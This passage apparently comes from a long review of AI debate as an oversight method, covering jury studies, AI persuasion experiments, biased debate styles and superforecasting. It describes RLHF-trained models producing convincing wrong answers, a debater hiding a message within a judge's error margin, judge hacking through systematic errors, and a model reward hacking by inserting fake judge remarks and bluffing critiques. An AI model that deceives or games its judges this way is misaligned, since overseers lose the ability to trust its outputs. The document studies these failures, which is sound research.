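Asking a good question is easier than assessing the answer, though. To measure jurors' accuracy, researchers often compare the jury's verdict with the one the trial judge would have given. In a classic American study, the two agreed in 78% of cases, and several studies have found that they disagree about as often in simple trials as in complex ones. Hans concludes that misunderstood science seldom leads to a wrong verdict. This may be too generous, because judges did poorly in the experiments, and a judge and jury who make the same mistake about a study will agree with each other.

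Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, examined 13 complex trials and considered 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. One of the trials that went wrong was about asbestosis, a lung disease. The plaintiffs' expert testified that it gets worse over time, and the defence called nobody to explain that its course varies. The jury awarded damages on the assumption that every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest of them. Debate should help with mistakes like this, because the jury heard only one side on this point, as in consultancy, and any juror could have understood the missing rebuttal.

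### How far a trial resembles a debate

Jurors and debate judges face the same question under different conditions, and the differences don't all favour one side of the argument. Jurors usually have no way to check a claim, whereas a debate judge might have verified quotations or a program to run. Jurors may also start out too trusting. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* quotes Chorn and Kovera as saying that mock jurors are less critical of research in a trial than outside one, perhaps because they assume the court has already screened it. Judges in a debate experiment, by contrast, know that one side is defending a false answer.

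Trial experts also don't practise against each other over thousands of rounds, and in the mock trials they follow the researchers' scripts. An honest AI debater might learn from practice that a step-by-step demonstration works where ordinary criticism fails, but a dishonest one could learn to give an equally clear demonstration of a flaw that isn't there.

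## Whether a single persuasive AI does better when it tells the truth

Debate rewards honesty only if a speaker defending the truth is more convincing than an equally able speaker who isn't. Mock trials can't test this, because the researchers write the experts' lines. Studies of AI persuasion come closer, since the model chooses its own arguments and the samples include thousands of people. In nearly all of them, though, one AI system talks to one person, with no opponent to challenge what it says.

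### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued by text for or against the theory, and the person rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

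| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

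Truth had no consistent advantage unless the researchers told the model to be accurate. GPT-4o was about as persuasive arguing for the theories as against them, while Claude did somewhat better arguing for them and Gemini did better arguing against them. Of the three newest models in the table, Claude raised belief the most and made the smallest share of false claims, so making more false claims doesn't seem to be what makes a model persuasive.

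In the first experiment, people even rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than those against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of five). They also found the model less adversarial when it argued for a theory. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because people had chosen theories they found somewhat credible, so a model that argued against one was challenging their judgement.

These results show how consultancy can fail. If all the theories are false and the ratings are treated as probabilities, people in the first experiment initially put the probability of the truth at about 45%. An honest adviser raised this to about 57%, and a dishonest one lowered it to about 31%. If the adviser is honest half the time, the average afterwards is 44%, so people change their minds a lot but on average get no closer to the truth.

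Truth did have some advantages. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the model had argued for a theory in the first experiment, people learned that it had misled them, and a second copy of the model rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This part of the experiment most resembles a debate, and the honest side won. But a debate judge doesn't know which speaker has been lying, and the dishonest side gets to answer the rebuttal.

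Truth had its biggest advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by only about nine points, and the rise could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, having to defend their verdicts publicly might also make debate judges more careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

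### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and stayed about as good at arguing against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as it had been without the new instruction.

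The model could still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention and leaving out context, which is called paltering. Even before the researchers asked for accuracy, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theories by about 11 points. A listener who checked every claim in such a conversation might find nothing wrong and still end up believing something false. The human consultants in the short-story experiments did much the same when they hid the decisive passage.

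When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, without telling it to be accurate, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. So developers can build models that give the truth an advantage. But that advantage comes from the model's honesty, not the listener's judgement, and Irving and colleagues proposed debate for systems that we can't assume are honest.

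### Advisers with a record of being wrong

People might be easier to mislead about conspiracies than about questions with a definite answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students got only 47% right. In the main experiments, people answered the questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the adviser was consistently right, consistently wrong or right half the time.

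People who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to follow the reliable AI adviser more often than the unreliable one (67% of the time compared with 21%). Without this feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Telling the truth helped the adviser only when people were already very confident of their answer. Perhaps those people knew enough to see what was wrong with a false argument, as the sceptics would expect.

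Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can have about an expert. The people in this experiment used the adviser's record well when they could see it, but couldn't infer it from the conversations alone. But developers want to use debate for questions where nobody can tell the judge afterwards who was right.

### More claims, whether or not they are true

If accuracy doesn't explain why a model is persuasive, the amount of information it gives might. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had three weeks to prepare. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. The AI models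 changed these ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI and a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. The AI still led these debaters by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Without that limit, the AI answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

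Limiting the AI also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims helped to persuade people too. The limit changed the length, speed and number of claims at once, so the experiment can't prove that the claims made the difference. However, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did.

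People hardly noticed when claims were false. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with whether people felt the speaker had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

These were opinions about policy, so there was no right answer. The study shows that false claims can persuade people who don't notice they are false, but it doesn't show that people reach false conclusions more often than true ones.

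Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already looked at what happens to accuracy when developers make a model more persuasive. In conversations with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models made 466,769 checkable claims. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate:

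- Of eight ways of instructing the models, telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models just had to be as persuasive as possible. But with this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by a recent version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions.
- That version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier one, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower.
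- For some smaller and open models, the researchers generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Lying may not have caused the extra persuasion. One model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information, although this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Conversations with more false claims also weren't more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The models may have made more false claims because they were saying more, perhaps after running short of true things to say.

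Training a model to persuade listeners doesn't reward accuracy when they respond to the number of claims and don't notice which are false. This is a problem even if lying doesn't make the model more persuasive.

### What training for approval did to wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to win approval and then had people check the models' work. One model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. It was trained with a reward model, which imitates human preferences. Another model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, which the researchers used as a stand-in for a human check.

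Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to check each reading answer and could see the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run it. The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions. The last two columns below show how often people approved the model's wrong answers before and after training.

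| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The reading model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence and keeping its argument consistent, whereas earlier it might have switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests people thought to run.

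Many researchers took this as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems with the training. The software had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have known the answer to about 87% of the questions, and the reward model never saw the story at all. The reading model could therefore learn to sound convincing even though it had no way to learn to answer correctly.

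Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or run new training for the programming task, where the cuts affected only about a third of the problems.

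*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate supervisors who have no time to check a long document. The experiments on debate also imitate such supervisors, but their judges were given verified quotations, and in debate they also had an opponent to point out what was missing.

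The original study is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence about what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth. The model learned to produce convincing wrong answers, and these fooled people who had access to the story, though only for three minutes. The repeated training is encouraging for debate, because the model learned to give correct answers once it had the facts and the reward model could check them. That corresponds to closing an information gap, and it is unclear whether anything similar would work for an expertise gap.

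*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training a model on human feedback greatly increased the share of its responses that got the top satisfaction rating. But the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and the use of true statements to mislead.

### Whether people are this easy to persuade in ordinary life

A common reply is that people aren't gullible. Costello and colleagues acknowledge research showing that strong arguments move people more than weak ones. Their own participants didn't believe everything the model told them, since the average change with GPT-4o was about 12 points out of 100. It can also be sensible to change your mind a little after hearing a dozen specific facts that are new to you. But if people were misled that way, making them less gullible wouldn't help much. They would need a way to check the facts, or someone to do it for them.

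Others doubt that persuasion in experiments carries over to ordinary life. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts that AI models beat the best human persuaders in studies, but argues that there is no sign of this in the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency could use these models. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly argues that this ability may be hard to turn into influence.

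The best test so far supports them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for a month. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the person's view moved a comparison group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

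Much of the difference arose because the chatbot often had no chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers changed it to encourage conversations about economics, 40% of the people it was trying to persuade never saw it mention the subject. If only the other 60% were affected, the effect on them was about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so passing remarks seem to be much weaker than a sustained argument.

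The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' was no longer detectable. The AI was also better than the canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, but months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

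These are good reasons to worry less about elections, but they offer little reassurance about judges. A judge reads a sustained argument on a set question, which is much more like the open conversation than eight weeks of passing remarks. Nor does it matter for training if the judge changes their mind a month later, because the developer has already used the verdict to reward the model.

### What an opponent would change

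These studies have nearly the same design as consultancy. Their results help explain why consultants in earlier experiments moved judges towards wrong answers about as often as right ones. They also fit Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

Debate can work even if telling the truth doesn't make a lone speaker more persuasive, because an opponent can supply what a speaker who misleads with true statements leaves out. If both debaters are copies of one model with the same word limit, neither can win just by making more claims than the other. The limit might also make both debaters less persuasive, as it did for the AI in the conversations about policy.

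Invented facts are harder to deal with because either debater can tell the judge that the other's claim is false, whether or not it is. A judge who can't check the claim or get one of the debaters to contradict itself has to decide which of them to believe, and the people in these studies were very poor at noticing when a speaker had made something up.

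## What sways judges when the other side can reply

An opponent can point out false claims and important omissions to the judge. It is less obvious how an opponent can counter an argument that is accurate but padded, or one that sounds more expert than it is. To test how much such things matter, Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one of 68 debates that AI models had written about four short detective stories.

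### The same evidence in a different style

In one of the stories, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One side accused Fiona Duncan, the real thief, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The other accused Colonel Barrow, an innocent guest whose baggy suit has large pockets. The judges hadn't read the story. Each side described the events, stressing the facts that suited it, made its accusation, and then answered the other side. The researchers told both sides to use only facts from the story.

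For each story there was one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones. In an altered debate, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a known bias:

- It kept returning to the facts it had stated at the start (anchoring).
- It relied on a logical fallacy, such as a false dilemma.
- It used legal or forensic jargon that added nothing.
- It used many more words than it needed, and one extra supporting reason.

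In half of the altered debates, the side accusing the culprit used the style, and in the other half, the side accusing the innocent suspect used it. Judges who cared only about the evidence would have voted much the same way in both halves.

Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used one of these styles, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Half the difference between those figures is the average shift towards the side using the style, 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. Only about 75 people judged each style, so none of these estimates was statistically significant alone, and the experiment can't show which styles work.

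In the ordinary debates, 70.8% of the 72 judges chose the first speaker. The styles therefore seem to have helped only the second speaker, though with so few judges this could easily be chance.

A shift like this would lower judges' accuracy more in close cases than in clear ones. In Liu and colleagues' fitted model, using one of the styles multiplied a side's odds of winning by about 1.44. If only the dishonest debater used it and the effect were the same elsewhere, a judge who would have been right 50% of the time would be right 41% of the time. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, who were right 88% of the time, would drop to about 84%. Training would probably teach honest debaters to use the same styles, and the effects might then roughly cancel out.

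The judges were right in only about 51% of the ordinary debates, which is no better than guessing. This is probably partly because the researchers chose as the second suspect in each story the innocent character whom readers of the original most often thought guilty. The judges also had no verified quotations, and each judged a single debate after one practice round.

### An opponent who couldn't answer the style

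The experiment's most important limit is that the opponent couldn't respond to the altered speeches. The researchers changed one side's speeches but left the other side's exactly as they were in the ordinary debate, so the opponent never got to say that the long argument contained nothing new, or that the false dilemma ignored a third possibility. The result shows that an opposing case alone doesn't cancel the effect of presentation. It is still unknown whether an opponent who attacked the presentation could cancel it.

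The researchers also had six AI models judge each altered debate, and kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6-point figure therefore covers only styles that had already swayed at least one AI judge. It is a poor guide to how far ordinary jargon sways people, but a somewhat better guide to the effect of styles learned in training, because training also keeps whatever sways the judge.

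Detective stories also don't require specialist knowledge, since anyone can understand heel marks and pockets. Jargon might sway a judge more when they can't tell whether it means anything, as seemed to happen with the jurors who relied on an expert's credentials when the testimony was technical.

### Who noticed, and what they looked at

After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed biased arguing. Of those who had read an altered debate, 55% said they had, compared with 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% correctly named the altered side, and 11% named both the side and the style.

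Judges who correctly named the side with the altered argument had voted for that side less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%). Noticing the style may have protected them from being swayed by it, but the question came after the verdict, so people may have been quicker to call a side biased if they had already rejected it. Noticing also didn't make them better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). An altered argument was as likely to be on the true side as on the false one, so marking it down for its style would sometimes count against the true side.

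Confidence didn't predict accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, confident judges did better than average. Experience of judging debates didn't help, and judges who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't.

Among the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. Most of this gap comes from the necklace story, where the heel marks give Fiona away. There, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with only four of the other 16, many of whom had focused on the colonel's pockets. In a story about a missing quarterback, the judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than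 the others (12 of 19 were right, against 31 of 41), and in the remaining two stories hardly anyone cited physical evidence.

So telling judges to look for physical evidence would have helped with one story out of four. It also wouldn't have stopped the styles from swaying them, since the judges who relied on physical evidence voted for the altered side 69% of the time, at least as often as the other judges.

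### Speaking first and speaking second

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the ordinary debates, where judges were right 75% and 32% of the time. If speaking order alone caused these gaps, it would matter far more than jargon or length.

But the speaking order was fixed for each story. The true side spoke first in the necklace and quarterback stories, and second in the briefcase and trophy stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. The quarterback and necklace stories may have been easier because the true side spoke first, or because their clues were clearer. Four stories are too few to average out differences in difficulty, although Liu and colleagues argue that they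 avoided this problem by balancing the order across stories.

By contrast, earlier work by Carro and colleagues with an AI judge suggested that taking turns favours whoever speaks second, so in their later study both debaters wrote each round at the same time. They also made a second version of every debate with the order of the arguments swapped, which developers could easily do too. If half of the judges see each order, neither debater gains from it on average, and a verdict that changes with the order suggests that the arguments didn't decide it.

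### Steering a judge with true statements

A debater might also influence the judge while winning honestly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a true answer usually has several good arguments for it, and the debater can choose which to give, how to frame them and how to order them. Suppose a debate is about whether a bridge is safe, and either of two sets of tests would prove that it is. One set also makes an engineering firm look careless, so a debater who wanted to harm that firm could use those tests. The opponent would supply a missing fact if it could change the verdict, but has no reason to object to this choice, because the firm's reputation doesn't affect who wins.

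The formal example in the paper is a debate about a long computation with random steps. Alice claims it ends in "yes" at least two thirds of the time. At each step she states the probability that the next digit is a 1, and the debaters then draw the digit at random with that probability. Bob can accept her figure or challenge it. If he challenges it, the judge estimates the probability by sampling and rules against Alice only if her figure is too far from the estimate. An estimate from samples is never exact, so the judge has to allow some margin, and Alice can vary her figures within that margin to send a message about something else.

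As an invented example, suppose each digit is really a 1 half the time and the judge tolerates errors of up to two percentage points. Alice knows a fact unrelated to the debate. She says 51% at every step if it is true and 49% if it is false. After 10,000 steps, the transcript will contain about 5,100 ones or about 4,900, and chance would rarely move either total by more than 100. Anyone who knows the code can tell whether the fact is true, even though none of Alice's figures was wrong enough to lose her the debate.

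Holland and colleagues measure the message in bits, where one bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the hidden fact is as likely to be true as false, a single digit in this example reveals

1 − H(0.51) ≈ 0.0003 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The amount each digit reveals grows with the square of the shading, so if Alice doubled the shading to two points, each digit would reveal about four times as much. The total can also grow in proportion to the number of rounds, until the hidden fact is fully revealed. So a long debate can convey a lot even if every report is nearly exact.

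Nothing in this example misleads the judge about the question under debate, and the verdict stays correct. The calculation measures what a reader could in principle extract from the transcript, not what a person would notice or come to believe. It therefore shows that accuracy rules leave a debater some freedom, but not how much that freedom lets the debater influence people.

The paper proposes that Bob also look for errors that persist across many rounds. A report of 51% can go unnoticed in any one round but becomes noticeable when repeated over thousands. This check gives the judge more work and blocks only this way of sending a message. It has no obvious equivalent for the bridge, where every statement is exactly true.

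### Why consistent mistakes are worse than random ones

Judges make mistakes even when nobody tries to manipulate them, and a dishonest debater can exploit those mistakes more easily if they are predictable. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Recursive protocols narrow a dispute step by step to a small claim.

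If a judge always gets a particular claim wrong, a liar who can steer the dispute to that claim wins every time, as with the false arguments in the earlier calculation of worst-case accuracy. Steering doesn't help the liar when the judge's errors are random, because a judge with a 10% chance of getting any claim wrong will reject each lie 90% of the time.

Random mistakes are also easy to reduce. If this judge considers the same claim three times independently and goes with the majority, accuracy rises from 90% to 97%. A judge with a consistent bias would repeat the same mistake each time, so *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats protection against systematic error as a separate requirement.

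The shift in the detective debates is closer to a consistent mistake, since individual judges disagreed but on average leaned towards the altered side. If only 41% of judges choose the honest side, a majority of 25 independent judges will be right just 18% of the time, so adding more judges makes the majority less likely to be right. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries might help if their members have different biases.

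They also stress that the relevant measure is the judge's accuracy on the claims a debater can steer towards. No experiment with human judges has measured this. Carro and colleagues, for instance, assigned the debaters their statements, so the debaters couldn't look for a claim that people tend to get wrong.

### Training debaters to win

To find out how debaters would use a judge's weaknesses, researchers have to reward them for winning. Arnesen and colleagues did this in 2024 by training a model to debate against itself about the hidden short stories, and the AI judge became more accurate. They didn't test whether debate training also improved the model's own answers.

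Two experiments in 2026 tested that with mathematics problems and a weaker AI model as judge. Kenton and colleagues, who ran one of them, report that Wells and colleagues found that the model solved more problems after training, but that the critic learned to win with spurious objections and exploitation of the judge got worse as training went on. Wells and colleagues used fairly easy problems, most of which the model could already solve, and limited how long it could reason.

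Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and got a better result. One copy of a Google Gemini model, called Alice, wrote a solution, and another, called Bob, criticised it. The judge considered each exchange eight times. If Alice won six of the verdicts, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice to win the judge's approval without a critic. They knew the right answers but used them only to evaluate the results.

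Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn more reward without doing the task better. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of Alice's solutions included remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Collecting eight verdicts per solution didn't prevent this, because all eight came from the same model and had the same weaknesses.

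With Bob there, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts. The judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start, and Alice's accuracy didn't fall. This is the best evidence so far that an opponent can protect a judge during training, though the result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. Bob also had to learn alongside Alice. In preliminary runs, a fixed critic produced results no better than having no critic.

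Some of Bob's critiques pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, and the judge found these convincing. Others quibbled over the wording of the problem and seldom won a majority of the verdicts. In most runs the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end of training he rarely conceded, and he behaved just like a Bob told to attack.

The rewards could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned during training to solve the problems anyway, because that was an easier way to win. But dishonest habits from a model's earlier training might be harder to override than an instruction.

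### A weaker judge and a second reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, and exploitation set in faster. A critique slowed it, and adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With the rebuttal, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and a single critique.

Replies had made little measurable difference in earlier experiments with AI debaters, and a rebuttal didn't help the normal judge here. So a reply may most help a judge who can't work out the answer alone, as the original proposal would predict. But with the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed and made up quotations, and Alice answered with emphatic and accusing language. Kenton and colleagues describe the improvement as tentatively positive but say they had hoped for different behaviour.

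A simpler experiment suggests that an opponent may mainly stop an adviser from exploiting the judge, and do little to lead the judge to the answer. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* uses a task like the one in which debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit. With a judge that didn't learn, accuracy under consultancy fell as the adviser became more capable, while accuracy under debate stayed level. But debate was hardly better than showing the same judge many random selections of pixels and combining its verdicts. When the judge could learn too, debate and consultancy did about equally well.

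### Knowing the truth and getting it across

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave Bob a fixed set of Alice's solutions and used the answer key to reward him. In one version he had to say whether each solution was right, and he learned to do this accurately. In the other he had to convince the judge of the true verdict, and he improved only slowly. So Bob could tell good solutions from bad ones but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

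This task is in one way harder than Bob's usual one, because he also had to defend Alice when she was right. In the main experiment, he only had to argue that she was wrong. Gould and colleagues (2026) reported a compatible result. Adding a critic made the judge more accurate, but optimising the critic to win added little.

The judge in these experiments could often check a critique by doing the mathematics, since it could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself before the researchers weakened it. A person judging a dispute in an unfamiliar field can't do that, so if a critic that knows the answer struggles to convince this judge, an honest debater may find it even harder to convince a person. But people may change their minds more readily than this judge did, or be easier to mislead, and nobody has yet trained debaters against human judges to find out.

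## Whether good judging is a general skill, and whether panels help

A developer could use better judges than ordinary volunteers. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges", people who judge so well that debaters, however persuasive, would have to be honest to win. The name comes from "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events better than their peers and many professionals.

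The plan requires judging to be a skill that some people reliably have more of. The skill must also carry over to new subjects.

### What the forecasting tournaments found

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university teams forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to give probabilities for questions such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. The tournament used the original Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. Answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, compared with 0.25 on the scale used in the COVID-19 experiment.

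Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 of these forecasters through 199 questions over two years. Their average score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability. The 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament. People who did well on one region or type of question also tended to do well on others.

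This persistence matters because luck can look like skill in a short test. Suppose 200 people each judge 20 debates, and each person has a 58% chance of being right on each debate. About seven of them will get at least 16 right, an accuracy of 80% or more. If a developer hired those seven, they would still have a 58% chance of being right on each new debate.

The best forecasters didn't fall back like this as a group. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues put the top 2% from the first year into elite teams, which beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Individuals were less consistent, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next (Kokotajlo, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, 2019). Teamwork and extra effort probably both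 helped the elite teams. Their members made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

Training and teamwork also helped ordinary forecasters. In the second year, for predictions made in the middle two weeks of a question, untrained people working alone scored 0.39. About 45 minutes of training improved this to 0.36, teamwork alone to 0.32, and the two together to 0.28. The superforecasters scored 0.19.

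No debate experiment has done the same for judges. Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges in their analysis, but they didn't test whether the best judges stayed the best on new subjects.

### Why a good forecaster might not be a good judge

The tournament doesn't show that good judgement is separate from knowledge. In the data from Mellers, Stone and colleagues, political knowledge and intelligence each had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy. All the questions were about politics and economics, so someone who followed the news closely had an advantage on most of them.

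The training may not have taught people much about assessing arguments either. Kokotajlo reports that only one of its principles, starting from how often similar events have happened, was correlated with better forecasts. Forecasters can get a good answer this way without weighing any arguments, but they need a record of similar cases, which may not exist for a new kind of AI system.

Forecasters also find out whether they were right. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as a fair way to find out whose estimates are more accurate on which topics. In this tournament, the researchers recalculated everyone's scores whenever a question closed. Debate judges can get such feedback only in practice debates.

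The biggest difference is that nobody in a forecasting tournament chooses events to fool the forecasters. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the months. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One surprise in 199 questions has little effect on an average score, but a debater trained to win would keep returning to whatever the judge gets wrong.

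### Whether lessons in reasoning carry over

Philosophers of education have argued since the 1980s about whether general reasoning skill exists. Robert Ennis held that some principles of critical thinking apply across many subjects, although people also need subject knowledge. John McPeck replied that thinking is always about something, and that what counts as a good reason differs from field to field. Irving and Askell's conjecture that the ability to evaluate arguments may transfer is closer to Ennis's view, while sceptics about debate are closer to McPeck's.

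Teaching critical thinking has some effect. In *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically*, Abrami, Bernard and colleagues (2015) combined many studies and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations, which would move an average student ahead of about 62% of students who hadn't had the teaching. The effects varied a lot between studies. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all helped, and both general and subject-based teaching could work. The gain doesn't seem to come only from weak studies, because the average was still 0.30 in true experiments, compared with 0.39 in studies with no comparison group, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023).

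A gain on a test taken soon after a course doesn't show that the skill will carry over to an unfamiliar field. *Easier Said Than Taught* (2026), a review of critical thinking in higher education, concludes that teaching within a subject helps students in similar situations, but that transfer to new ones is "elusive". *An Evaluative Review of Barriers to Critical Thinking* (2023) treats critical thinking as a general skill but acknowledges a problem with transfer. Longer programmes may not solve this problem. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016) found that students' critical thinking improves substantially while they are at college, but that teaching it across the whole curriculum doesn't necessarily add any long-term gain.

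*Cognitive Training* (2022) goes further and concludes that training in one mental task never improves performance on very different ones. But its evidence comes from programmes that train general mental abilities, so it is less relevant to lessons in evaluating arguments.

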